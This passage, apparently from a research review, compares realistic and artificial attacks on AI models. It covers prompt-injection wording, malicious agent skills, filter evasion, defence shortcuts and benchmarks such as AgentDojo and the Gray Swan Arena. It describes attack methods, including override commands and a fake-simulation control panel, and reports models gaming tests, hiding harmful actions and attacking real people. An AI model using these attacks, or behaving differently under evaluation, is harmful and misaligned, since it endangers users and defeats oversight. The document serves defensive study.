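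A real attacker wouldn't have to accept these drops in success rate either. The rewriting process rewarded only evasion of the probe, but an attacker would also want the injection to succeed and could keep the original wherever the rewrite did worse. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, objective attacks generally remained among the least effective in every version, so the ranking of attack types doesn't seem to depend on the original wording.

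### Does commanding language help?

Wu and Lim (2026) isolated the effect of wording even more tightly in *Decision Hijacking*. They adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, an older collection of injection tests, and changed only how the attacker's request was worded. Their target was Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that receives a description of the situation and a list of possible actions. It returns a choice with a probability for each action, and writes no text.

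A plain request raised the probability of the attacker's action by about 0.043 on average. Adding a command to ignore previous instructions reduced that increase by 0.032, or roughly three-quarters. Rewriting the plain request in natural, conversational language reduced it by only 0.006. Wu and Lim had expected the natural version to work as well as the plain one.

Jev chose the attacker's action in 2.0% of calls with the plain request, 1.3% with the more natural wording and none with the blunter override command. But all the successes came from a single goal, involving emergency dispatch, so these rates are weak evidence by themselves. The changes in probability are better evidence because they kept the same direction when the researchers left that goal out.

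Claiming that the planted text was relevant to the user's task made even less difference. An introduction calling it "directly related" raised the attacker's probability by 0.003 compared with a neutral introduction, and a milder claim of relevance lowered it by about the same amount. Both changes are far below 0.02, which Wu and Lim had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a different order with an ordinary language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It tested four versions of the same request in each of 20 scenarios. Assigning the agent a new role worked 75% of the time, invoking authority 60%, presenting the action as helpful to the user 55%, and asking plainly 25%.

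These results hint that this older model responded to commanding language. They also fit the idea that any reason works better than none, since the helpful version succeeded nearly as often as the authoritative one. With 20 trials per version, none of the differences Rashidi tested reached the usual threshold for significance, although the difference between the authoritative version and a plain request came close (p = 0.054).

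Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the authoritative version in its 20 trials. However, in 9 of them it answered without using any tool and so was not exposed to the injection, which leaves only 11 trials as evidence that it resisted.

In larger tests with undisguised commands, success depended heavily on the target model. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, found a success rate of 53% on GPT-4o-mini, 3% on the newer GPT-5-mini and zero in 164 runs on two Claude 4.5 models.

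The location of an injection can matter more than its wording. In Wang's tests, the model DeepSeek Chat followed none of the 24 injections planted in the agent's stored memory, but all 8 that arrived in the result of a tool call. A test that put a disguised injection in one place and a blunt one in the other would therefore mostly measure the effect of location.

### Malicious skills must first be selected

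Some agents extend their abilities with *skills*, packages of instructions and programs that other people publish. A program called a router ranks the available skills by how well they match the user's task. An attacker who publishes a malicious skill needs the router to choose it and the agent to run the harmful program inside it. The router can stop an attack much as a detector does, even though it isn't a security check.

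In *Surviving the Router*, Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic ways of writing such skills, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the target model. SkillJect, an earlier method, ignores the router. Their own method, CORSA, first rewrites the skill until the router ranks it highly, then keeps rewriting it, rewarding versions that are both selected and executed. Each malicious skill competed with 2,000 harmless ones.

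| Method | Router ranked the skill first | Harmful program ran | Harmful program ran, once ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillJect | 11.0% | 10.0% | about 91% |
| CORSA | 32.3% | 22.0% | about 68% |

GPT-5.4 also judged that CORSA's injected text blended in better, so the more natural attack had more than twice the success rate. Once the router had selected a skill, however, SkillJect's was more likely to run the harmful program, as the last column shows by dividing the second by the first. CORSA succeeded more often overall because the router selected its skills three times as often, which more than made up for their weaker effect on the agent.

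The 91% is only approximate. In two of the paper's finer breakdowns, SkillJect's overall success rate is slightly higher than its selection rate, which is impossible under the stated definitions.

Najjar and colleagues then added a reward for blending in to CORSA. The router ranked the resulting skills first more often, but the harmful program ran less often overall. Only the reward changed, so this is better evidence of a trade-off than the comparison between CORSA and SkillJect. A harder search may still explain part of the drop.

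Blending an injection into the surrounding text did little to hide it from security scanners that examine the whole package. In a test with one harmful program, the most sensitive combination of scanner and language model flagged 19 of 24 CORSA skills and 7 of 8 SkillJect skills. Both methods hide the harmful code in the same kind of helper program, which more natural instructions don't disguise.

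### When "success" means passing a filter

Some reported success rates were measured without an agent. *AttackEval*, by a different Wang (2026), tested 250 injections of ten kinds against filters of increasing strictness and counted an injection as successful if it got past the filter. With no filter, every kind therefore scored 100%, including commands that a modern model might always refuse.

At the strictest level, 24% of direct override commands got through, compared with 44% of emotional appeals and 48% of injections that used flattery or promised rewards. This supports the claim that natural language evades filters better than commands do, but it doesn't show whether an agent would obey the injections. There were only 25 prompts of each kind, so 24% is six prompts.

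Injections hidden by encoding or by swapping characters got through most often, 76% of the time, although any person would find the text strange. Wang nevertheless reports a correlation of 0.71 between stealth and success against the strictest filter. Some correlation was almost guaranteed, because half of the stealth score depends on how few typical injection keywords a prompt contains, and the filter also checks for those keywords.

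Wang also gives a success rate of 97.6% for combining encoded text with an emotional appeal, but that figure comes from a formula that adds a bonus to the chance that at least one of two separate prompts would pass. A single prompt that contains both has two features that might trigger the filter, so it could easily pass less often than a prompt with only one of them.

### Why disguise has become more useful

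According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models that hadn't been exposed to such attacks in training often followed the instructions. As models improved, attackers began to borrow from social engineering, which means manipulating people through false pretexts. The company now finds that the most effective real attacks "increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple prompt overrides".

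Its example is an email from 2025 that looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. In testing with one user request, the email worked 50% of the time. According to OpenAI, programs that separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones don't usually catch attacks this well developed.

This is a company's own observation, reported without counts, and it covers only the most effective attacks. The company also says that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak information fail because its training leads it to refuse. The observation therefore doesn't show that disguised injections succeed more often than blunt ones on average.

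The most likely explanation for the overall pattern is that developers have trained models and detectors mainly on blunt attacks. Pai's extra examples are the most direct evidence, because they raised Gemini's detection rate by 36 points with nothing else about the detector changed. The evidence about the agents themselves is more circumstantial. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an objective attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests, it called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time. It did so much less often when it resisted false facts or misread data. Newer models also refuse open commands more often, but they differ from older ones in many ways besides their training against injections.

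Training on disguised attacks may not be enough, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. OpenAI compares the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The agents in the refund case could check the buyer's claim against the order record, but agents in real use may have no such record. Better training examples should remove most of the advantage of disguise if it works mainly because agents haven't seen enough disguised attacks, but much of the advantage will remain if the main reason is that agents lack the information to check a claim.

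Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a statement's source has the authority to settle the matter, instead of whether the text looks like an attack. CaMeL, one of the defences they tested, works similarly. It tracks where each value came from and accepts important values only from trusted sources. It reduced the success rate of both objective attacks and false facts to 1.3%, so disguise gave the attacker no advantage. But agents completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 95.3% without it.

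## Do tests with unrealistic attacks say anything about realistic ones?

Unrealistic attacks can be much faster and easier to produce than realistic ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) timed several of each kind in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. PGD, which freely changes a malware detector's numerical inputs, took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which changes a real Windows program and runs it to check that it still works, took 45 seconds. Producing 1,500 examples would therefore take three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. Realistic attacks also need more engineering. PGD comes with standard software libraries, while anyone running live malware has to isolate it so that it can't damage the tester's computer.

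Tests with unrealistic attacks can also show the worst case. A classifier that resists every pixel change of up to 16 steps will resist every realistic attack within that limit, because those attacks are a subset of the changes it resists.

But this works only if the search is thorough and covers the realistic attacks. A model could pass a test made up only of commands to ignore previous instructions and still obey injections disguised as an analyst's prose.

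If a model fails an unrealistic test, it has a flaw, but a real attacker may not be able to exploit it. For example, many of the attacks on phishing data described earlier no longer worked once the altered inputs had to obey the rules linking different features.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

Developers also use artificial attacks to harden models, by training them to label the altered inputs correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether hardening a model with unrealistic attacks protects it against realistic ones. In three settings, they compared this approach with hardening on the same number of realistic examples.

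For **text**, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which swaps characters and might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which swap words for synonyms. A spelling corrector stopped 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

PGD changed the features of botnet traffic freely, and none of its outputs obeyed the known rules for such traffic. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes related features together, so changing the number of packets also changes the number of bytes.

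For **Windows malware**, the realistic attack was AIMED. The three unrealistic attacks were PGD and two versions of an evolutionary search called MoEvA2. One version of MoEvA2 obeyed rules linking the features, but it still counted as unrealistic because nobody could be sure that a working program with those features existed.

The table shows the share of attacked inputs that each model still labelled correctly. In the text rows, the last column is for models hardened with TextFooler.

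| Inputs | Realistic attack in the test | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic attacks | Hardened with realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film-review sentences | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News items | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
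| News items | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave partial protection against realistic attacks for text, complete protection for botnet traffic and none for malware. For text, the PWWS results are the fairer comparison, because none of the models had trained on that attack. Against PWWS, training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler gave. Against TextFooler, it gave 12% to 31%.

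The text attacks differed less in realism than you would expect from their labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues count synonym swaps as realistic because such swaps can meet all four of Morris and colleagues' constraints, but Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, often broke those constraints. The results therefore don't show how well either kind of training protects against swaps that preserve meaning. With either kind of training, even the best model mislabelled more than half of the attacked texts.

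For botnets, the unrealistic examples were arguably the better choice. Training on PGD barely affected how well the detectors separated ordinary traffic from botnet traffic, while training on FENCE lowered a standard score for this on the Virut data from 80 to 72. (The paper's text puts the protection from PGD at 96% in one place and 99.7% in another, slightly below the 100% in its results table.)

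The 100% may be due as much to FENCE as to the detectors. FENCE follows the model's gradients. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests, gradient attacks failed against some botnet detectors that a long evolutionary search then beat. So a hardened detector that stops FENCE could still fail against a better search.

### Why the results differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by how closely the unrealistic examples resembled the realistic ones. They measured whether the two attacks moved an input in the same direction, using cosine similarity, on which unrelated directions score 0. They also measured how far each attack moved the input:

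$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}.$$

Here $D$ is distance, $x$ is the original input, $\hat{x}$ is the altered version, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. For malware, that is the nearest harmless program. A score of 0.5 means that $\hat{x}$ is half as far from $x$ as $x^{nn}$ is.

| Setting | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection |
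|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 | Partial |
| Botnet traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 | Complete |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 | None |

These measures separate malware from the other two settings, but they don't explain why botnet detectors gained more than text classifiers. The directions were about equally similar for botnets and text, and the distances matched better for text. On two of the three botnets, FENCE moved the traffic about four times as far as PGD did.

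A better explanation is the number of weaknesses to fix. Both botnet attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one attack would also have corrected the weakness that the other used. The text classifiers seem to have had many weaknesses. In the model's internal representation, TextFooler's examples were 72% more widely spread than DeepWordBug's for positive film reviews, but only 6% more for inoffensive tweets. Training on DeepWordBug for four times as many rounds did not close the gap.

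For malware, the unrealistic examples did not include anything like the realistic ones. The realistic attack, AIMED, moved a program an average of 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while the unrealistic attacks moved it 2% of that distance or less. The 42 may come largely from a few extreme programs, because AIMED's standard deviation is probably 629. The paper lists that figure beside an attack whose average is 0.02, but 1,500 distances with that average can't vary so much. Still, the unrealistic attacks had a small limit on total change that AIMED didn't have, so being unrealistic in one respect did not make them more powerful overall.

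Making the examples obey rules about the features did not solve this problem. Every example from the constrained version of MoEvA2 obeyed the researchers' rules, but training on them was no more useful than training on PGD's examples, all of which broke the rules. Constrained MoEvA2 also took 36 seconds per example, nearly as long as AIMED.

Dyrmishi and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, generating more never will. They increased the number of malware examples only fourfold, from 1,500 to 6,000, and did not try much larger changes to each program. Their result is still a good reason to check a fast, unrealistic attack against a few realistic ones before relying on it.

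### Defences that recognise the look of an attack

A model trained on artificial attacks may also fail to learn what makes an instruction malicious. If nearly every attack in the training data contains an override command and almost no harmless text does, the model can label nearly everything correctly just by checking for the command.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in defences against prompt injection. Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, retrain the language model, while others are separate programs that screen its input. The researchers used only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake.

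In one experiment, each prompt contained two exam questions. Without a defence, Meta's Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions in a collection covering many subjects. With StruQ, it refused 90% of the second questions but 6% of the first. With SecAlign, the open model Mistral refused 89.6% of the second and 1.1% of the first. Injections in the training data often come at the end of a prompt, and the models had apparently learned to refuse whatever came last.

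Some of this may be intended behaviour. A model trained to do one task and disregard any later ones will treat a second question as an intrusion, even if the user asked it. The wording of the two questions doesn't show who wrote them, so a model that judges by the text alone has little basis for telling a user's question from an attacker's.

Another experiment used 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. The screening program ProtectAIv2 rejected 53.9% of these, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts. LakeraGuard rejected 58.5%, compared with 9.1%. Li and colleagues report rises of 40 to 50 percentage points in both retrained models and screening programs, and attribute them to a single added word. In their data, only these two programs had rises that large, and the two sets of prompts differed in more than the suspicious words.

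Removing the words from the same prompts gives a better estimate of their effect. ProtectAIv2's rejection rate fell by 30 percentage points, but LakeraGuard's fell by only 11, to 47.7%. Something else about the prompts must have caused most of LakeraGuard's mistakes.

These experiments don't measure how many attacks the defences miss, but Pai's detectors caught nearly all blunt injections and far fewer disguised ones, which suggests that these defences would probably miss more disguised attacks too. A defence that relies on how an attack looks can therefore score very well on a test with blunt attacks, but reject harmless text that looks similar and miss disguised attacks.

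### Ignoring an injection can damage the task

An attack success rate also doesn't show how a defended model handled the injected text when it resisted the attack. Suppose a user asks for a translation of some product reviews, and one review contains an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. The model should translate that instruction along with everything else. If the model deletes it, the model has resisted the injection, but the translation is incomplete.

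Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, designed 1,168 cases in which a model's output shows what it did with planted text. In one, the task is to list the universities in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

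Security is the share of cases in which the model did not answer the planted question, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore the text. None of the 48 combinations of model, settings and defence did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had 47.8% security and 96.5% fidelity. With a version of SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3%, but its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

Defences with similar security could differ widely in how much they harmed the model's ability to do its task. Hermon and colleagues reran the cases in which the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had answered the planted question, this time with each defence. With SecAlign, the model processed the text correctly in 54.0% of these cases and ignored it in 36.6%. With another defence, DefensiveTokens, it processed the text correctly in 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%. The model almost never answered the planted question under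 either defence, so a test of attack success alone would have rated them about equal.

Security doesn't require this loss. Hermon and colleagues gave the SecAlign version of the smaller model further training that rewarded processing the text most, ignoring it less, and obeying it least. On document editing, which the new training did not include, correct processing rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the model still obeyed in fewer than 1% of cases. The loss seems to have come largely from training that rewarded the model for resisting but not for keeping the text.

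The tester's choice of artificial wording also affected the results. Models answered 12.0% of planted questions when the wording was plain and 37.0% when the injection imitated a completed reply to the original task. They dropped the text in 27.8% of cases when the injection told them to ignore the context, compared with 18.5% for the imitation reply. All the wordings were fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

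Hermon and colleagues adapted 252 cases from InjecAgent, in which obeying the injection means calling a tool the attacker controls instead of answering a harmless question.

| Model | Answered the planted question | Called the attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 6.0% |
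| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The two Llama models with SecAlign were much more secure than Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first test, but slightly less secure in the second. One plausible reason is that answering a geography question does no harm, so a model that answers it may still refuse to call an attacker's tool. The tasks also differed in other ways, and developers may have trained newer models on cases like InjecAgent's, which have been public for years. Whatever the reason, a tester who used only the harmless questions would have chosen the slightly less secure models for the second task.

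### When the model recognises the test

An artificial test can also mislead because the target model detects that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

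The 96% figure includes every run in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was. To know whether the model can tell tests from real use, we would also need to know how often it considers this during ordinary work.

Models may also recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A tester who counted only stated suspicions would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

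A model's ability to recognize a test distorts the results only if it changes what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied this at OpenAI with agents that had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved inappropriately more often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

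The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that this was an evaluation, the results did not change significantly. Naming the correct objective substantially improved the results, and naming a wrong one substantially worsened them. A model's belief about what the tester is looking for therefore seems to matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

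A smaller experiment fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line about a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the line also hinted at what the tester wanted by saying that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. The same line cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

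Other results also suggest that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals in transcripts of automated behaviour tests and found that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

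None of these experiments measured how often jailbreaks or injections succeed, so we don't know how much recognizing a test changes an attack's success rate. It could lower the rate if the model becomes more careful, or raise it if the model infers that nothing real is at stake. A crude injection in an obviously invented company's email might let the model detect both that someone is attacking it and that the situation isn't real.

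Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is artificial. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

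## How have benchmark designers handled the tension?

A benchmark is a set of test cases scored in a fixed way so that researchers can compare models or attacks tested at different times. Its designers must decide in advance how to treat an attack that works but that no real attacker would use. Some cap the size of the change an attack can make to the input. Others discard unacceptable attacks afterwards, limit where the attacker can write, or count an attack as successful only if it also goes unnoticed.

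### Fixing a budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attacks that change pixels within a set limit. In the best-known ranking for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard test runs four attacks on every image, and the classifier gets credit only if it labels the image correctly under all four. A score of 70% therefore means that the classifier mislabeled 30% of the images, either before any attack or under at least one.

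This constraint is the same for everyone and a computer can check it exactly, so testers can put all their effort into finding the strongest attack. The maintainers also accept attacks designed for a particular classifier and lower that classifier's score if these attacks find more failures. They exclude some kinds of defence, such as those that rely on randomness, because the standard attacks can fail against them even when the classifier isn't robust.

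The result estimates one point on the frontier. Two classifiers with the same score at a budget of 8 could differ widely at a budget of 4. The score also doesn't measure whether people would notice the changes, and in the *Hide and Seek* experiment people noticed most noise attacks of about this size when they could see the original. Attacks made with stickers or paint exceed the budget, so a high rank isn't evidence that a classifier resists them. The word-pair filter that Boreiko and colleagues used for jailbreaks has the same design, but it limits perplexity instead of pixel changes.

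### Discarding what people reject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE*, usually called AdvGLUE, by applying 14 kinds of attack to standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They then filtered the altered texts automatically and had human annotators judge those that remained. They report that about 90% of the attacks' outputs either changed the meaning or misled the annotators too.

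People can catch changes in meaning that a similarity score misses, so the texts that remain after their review make a much better test. But a model's accuracy on those texts doesn't measure how often an attacker succeeds. Suppose an attack fools a model on 80% of seeds and people reject 90% of its successes. Its valid success rate is 8%, which readers can't calculate from the surviving texts without the discard rate.

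As with the phishing pages described earlier, the discard rate probably exaggerates how much an attacker would lose by keeping texts valid. AdvGLUE's texts are also fixed, and many came from attacks aimed at BERT and similar models. A newer model may do well because the attacks suit older ones.

### Limiting where the attacker can write

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that work with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. The tester can write anything in certain slots in the material the agent reads, such as the body of an email. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker achieved their goal.

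*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for agents that browse the web. Its attacker is an ordinary website user who can post a comment or report a problem but can't alter the site itself. Zhang and colleagues' refund case is stricter, since the buyer can write only where a buyer normally could.

These limits ensure that an outsider could have delivered the text. They also let testers put new attacks in the same slots, so the benchmark can remain useful after its original attacks are outdated. But neither AgentDojo nor WASP tests concealment, as Dziemian and colleagues note in a comparison of benchmarks. If an agent pays the attacker and then tells the user about the payment, AgentDojo still counts the attack as successful.

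The score also depends heavily on what the tester writes in the slots. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, first tried AgentDojo's template, which presents the attacker's goal as an important message. It worked in 10.4% of scenarios with the open model Qwen3.6-35B and in 4.1% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Their system instead writes a new injection for each scenario, working through a catalogue of 132 techniques and revising the attempts that fail. With hundreds of attempts per scenario, it succeeded in more than 70% of AgentDojo's scenarios. Both methods used the same slots, so a low score with the template mostly shows that the template is out of date.

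WASP's results have a different problem, because an attack can fail when the agent lacks the skill to carry it out. In its first tests, agents began to follow the injection in up to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". A more capable agent that was just as likely to follow the injection would do more harm.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

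Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena requires concealment for an attack to count as successful. In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues published the results of this three-week competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Eighteen involved agents that call tools, such as a shopping service, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

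Each scenario had one injection point, in a place an outsider could plausibly control, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement beside a web page. The harmful action also had to be related to the agent's task. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might insert a security hole instead.

Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They read the agent's response to each attempt, chose whether to submit it for judging, and submitted about a quarter. A program then checked for the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the reply concealed it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Excluding four scenarios from a trial round, the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

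In 32 scenarios, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harm and hid it. Seven others used only a program that checked for the harm, so an attack could count even if the agent told the user everything. Two checked only the agent's reply.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because participants knew more than real attackers would. That is reasonable with respect to knowledge, but more skilled attackers with the same knowledge could still achieve higher rates.

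The injections themselves didn't have to be inconspicuous, because they only had to fool the agent and the organisers had asked companies to switch off any filters around their models. In the most reusable attack, the planted text said that the agent was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With small changes, this attack worked in 21 scenarios and against 9 models, although anyone who read it would have been suspicious.

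A language model also labelled each attempt with the strategies it used, about four on average. Attempts that hid the instruction in legitimate-looking content succeeded 3.4% of the time, the same rate as attempts that openly told the agent to override its rules. Because the labels overlap, these rates can't isolate the effect of disguise, but they show no obvious advantage from it when there was no filter to evade.

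More realistic scenarios may also have been harder to attack. The success rate was 2.5% for coding agents, 3.1% for computer use and 4.8% for other tool use. The coding scenarios used records of real coding agents at work, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these looked more like the data in the models' safety training. But the three settings also differed in their tasks and harmful actions, so the comparison is weak evidence that realism made attacks harder.

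### How many attacks worked but were disclosed?

Any success rate for injections can be split into attacks that the agent disclosed to the user and attacks that it didn't. The Arena's published figures nearly allow this, because for several models they include the share of harmful actions for which the reply also passed its check. Dividing the success rate by that share gives a rough rate of harmful actions, whether concealed or not.

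| Model | Success rate | Harmful actions whose reply also passed | Implied rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |

The concealment condition roughly halved the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and cut it to about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus under this condition, but would have been only about 8 times as vulnerable without it, so part of Opus's lead comes from what it told the user after doing the harm.

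The remaining harmful actions weren't necessarily disclosed, though. In some scenarios the agent also had to give the user a false reason for its action, so an agent that did the harm without mentioning it would fail the check, as would one that obeyed in a hesitant tone. But participants who saw an agent confess had little reason to submit the attempt, so some disclosed successes probably never reached the judges. The data therefore don't show how many attacks succeeded but were disclosed.

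### When search matters more than the constraint

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) later used the Arena's scenarios to test an automated attacker called PIMiner. A language model writes an injection, analyzes why it failed and tries again, up to ten times. PIMiner also keeps a library of strategies from earlier targets, and a second program chooses up to three of them for each new scenario. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner succeeded on its first try in 28.6% of scenarios. The researchers compare this with the 1.0% that people averaged against the same model.

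The two rates aren't comparable. PIMiner's 28.6% is six successes in 21 scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 52%. It also excludes PIMiner's earlier practice attempts on the Arena's other 20 scenarios, which included Sonnet 4.5 as a target. The 1.0% for people includes all their practice and the attempts of beginners who soon gave up.

The automated attacker may also have had an easier goal, since Wang and colleagues don't mention concealment in their definition of success. But this would explain little of the gap, because the rate for people would have been only about 2.7% even without the check on the reply.

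The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of measure matters. PIMiner succeeded in one of the 21 scenarios (4.8%) within ten tries. People succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 (35%), but they made about 12,000 attempts, or more than 300 per scenario.

PIMiner's designers also ran fairer comparisons, changing the attacker but keeping the scenarios and the number of tries the same. Without its strategy library and notes on other scenarios, PIMiner's success within ten tries fell by 18 to 20 percentage points, averaged over four target models. In another test, they gave the library to PAIR, the method that keeps rewording a request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the injections and GPT-4o-mini as the target, PAIR's success rate rose from 14% to 52%.

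Better search nearly quadrupled the success rate in that test, while the Arena's concealment condition cut rates to between a quarter and a half of their level without it. The effects are similar in size, though they can't be compared exactly because the targets differed. A lower success rate under a benchmark's realism condition could therefore be due to a weaker attacker as much as a harder task.

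Restricting an attacker can even raise its measured success rate. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts per scenario against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded in 40% of scenarios when it could use any technique, and in 64% when it could only insert fake turns of conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique, so its search must have missed many available attacks.

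### One joint score or two separate ones

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) makes the AI agent the attacker rather than the target. It had eight models look for weaknesses in simulated web services, and a run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and avoided conduct that would expose a human security tester or damage the service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 53.8% of its runs, and the eight models together succeeded in 43.8%.

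No defender was trying to detect the agents. Instead, three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether it was stealthy. All three were also among the models under test. Each pair of judges agreed on 90% to 94% of runs, but they could share mistakes, and Dawson and Wood leave validation by human experts to future work. The agents were not told to be stealthy, so the score measures their default behaviour, not the best they could do.

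The joint score also depends on the mix of tasks. Of the 14 tasks, one had a 100% success rate for every model and four had no successes at all. Technical faults and reruns left some models with more runs on the easy tasks than on the hard ones. Dawson and Wood argue that the unequal numbers don't bias the comparison, since each model's score is a share of its own runs. But giving every task equal weight changes the leading models' scores considerably.

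| Model | Joint score as published | Joint score with equal weight for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 43.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 50.4% | 42.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 40.0% | 40.0% |

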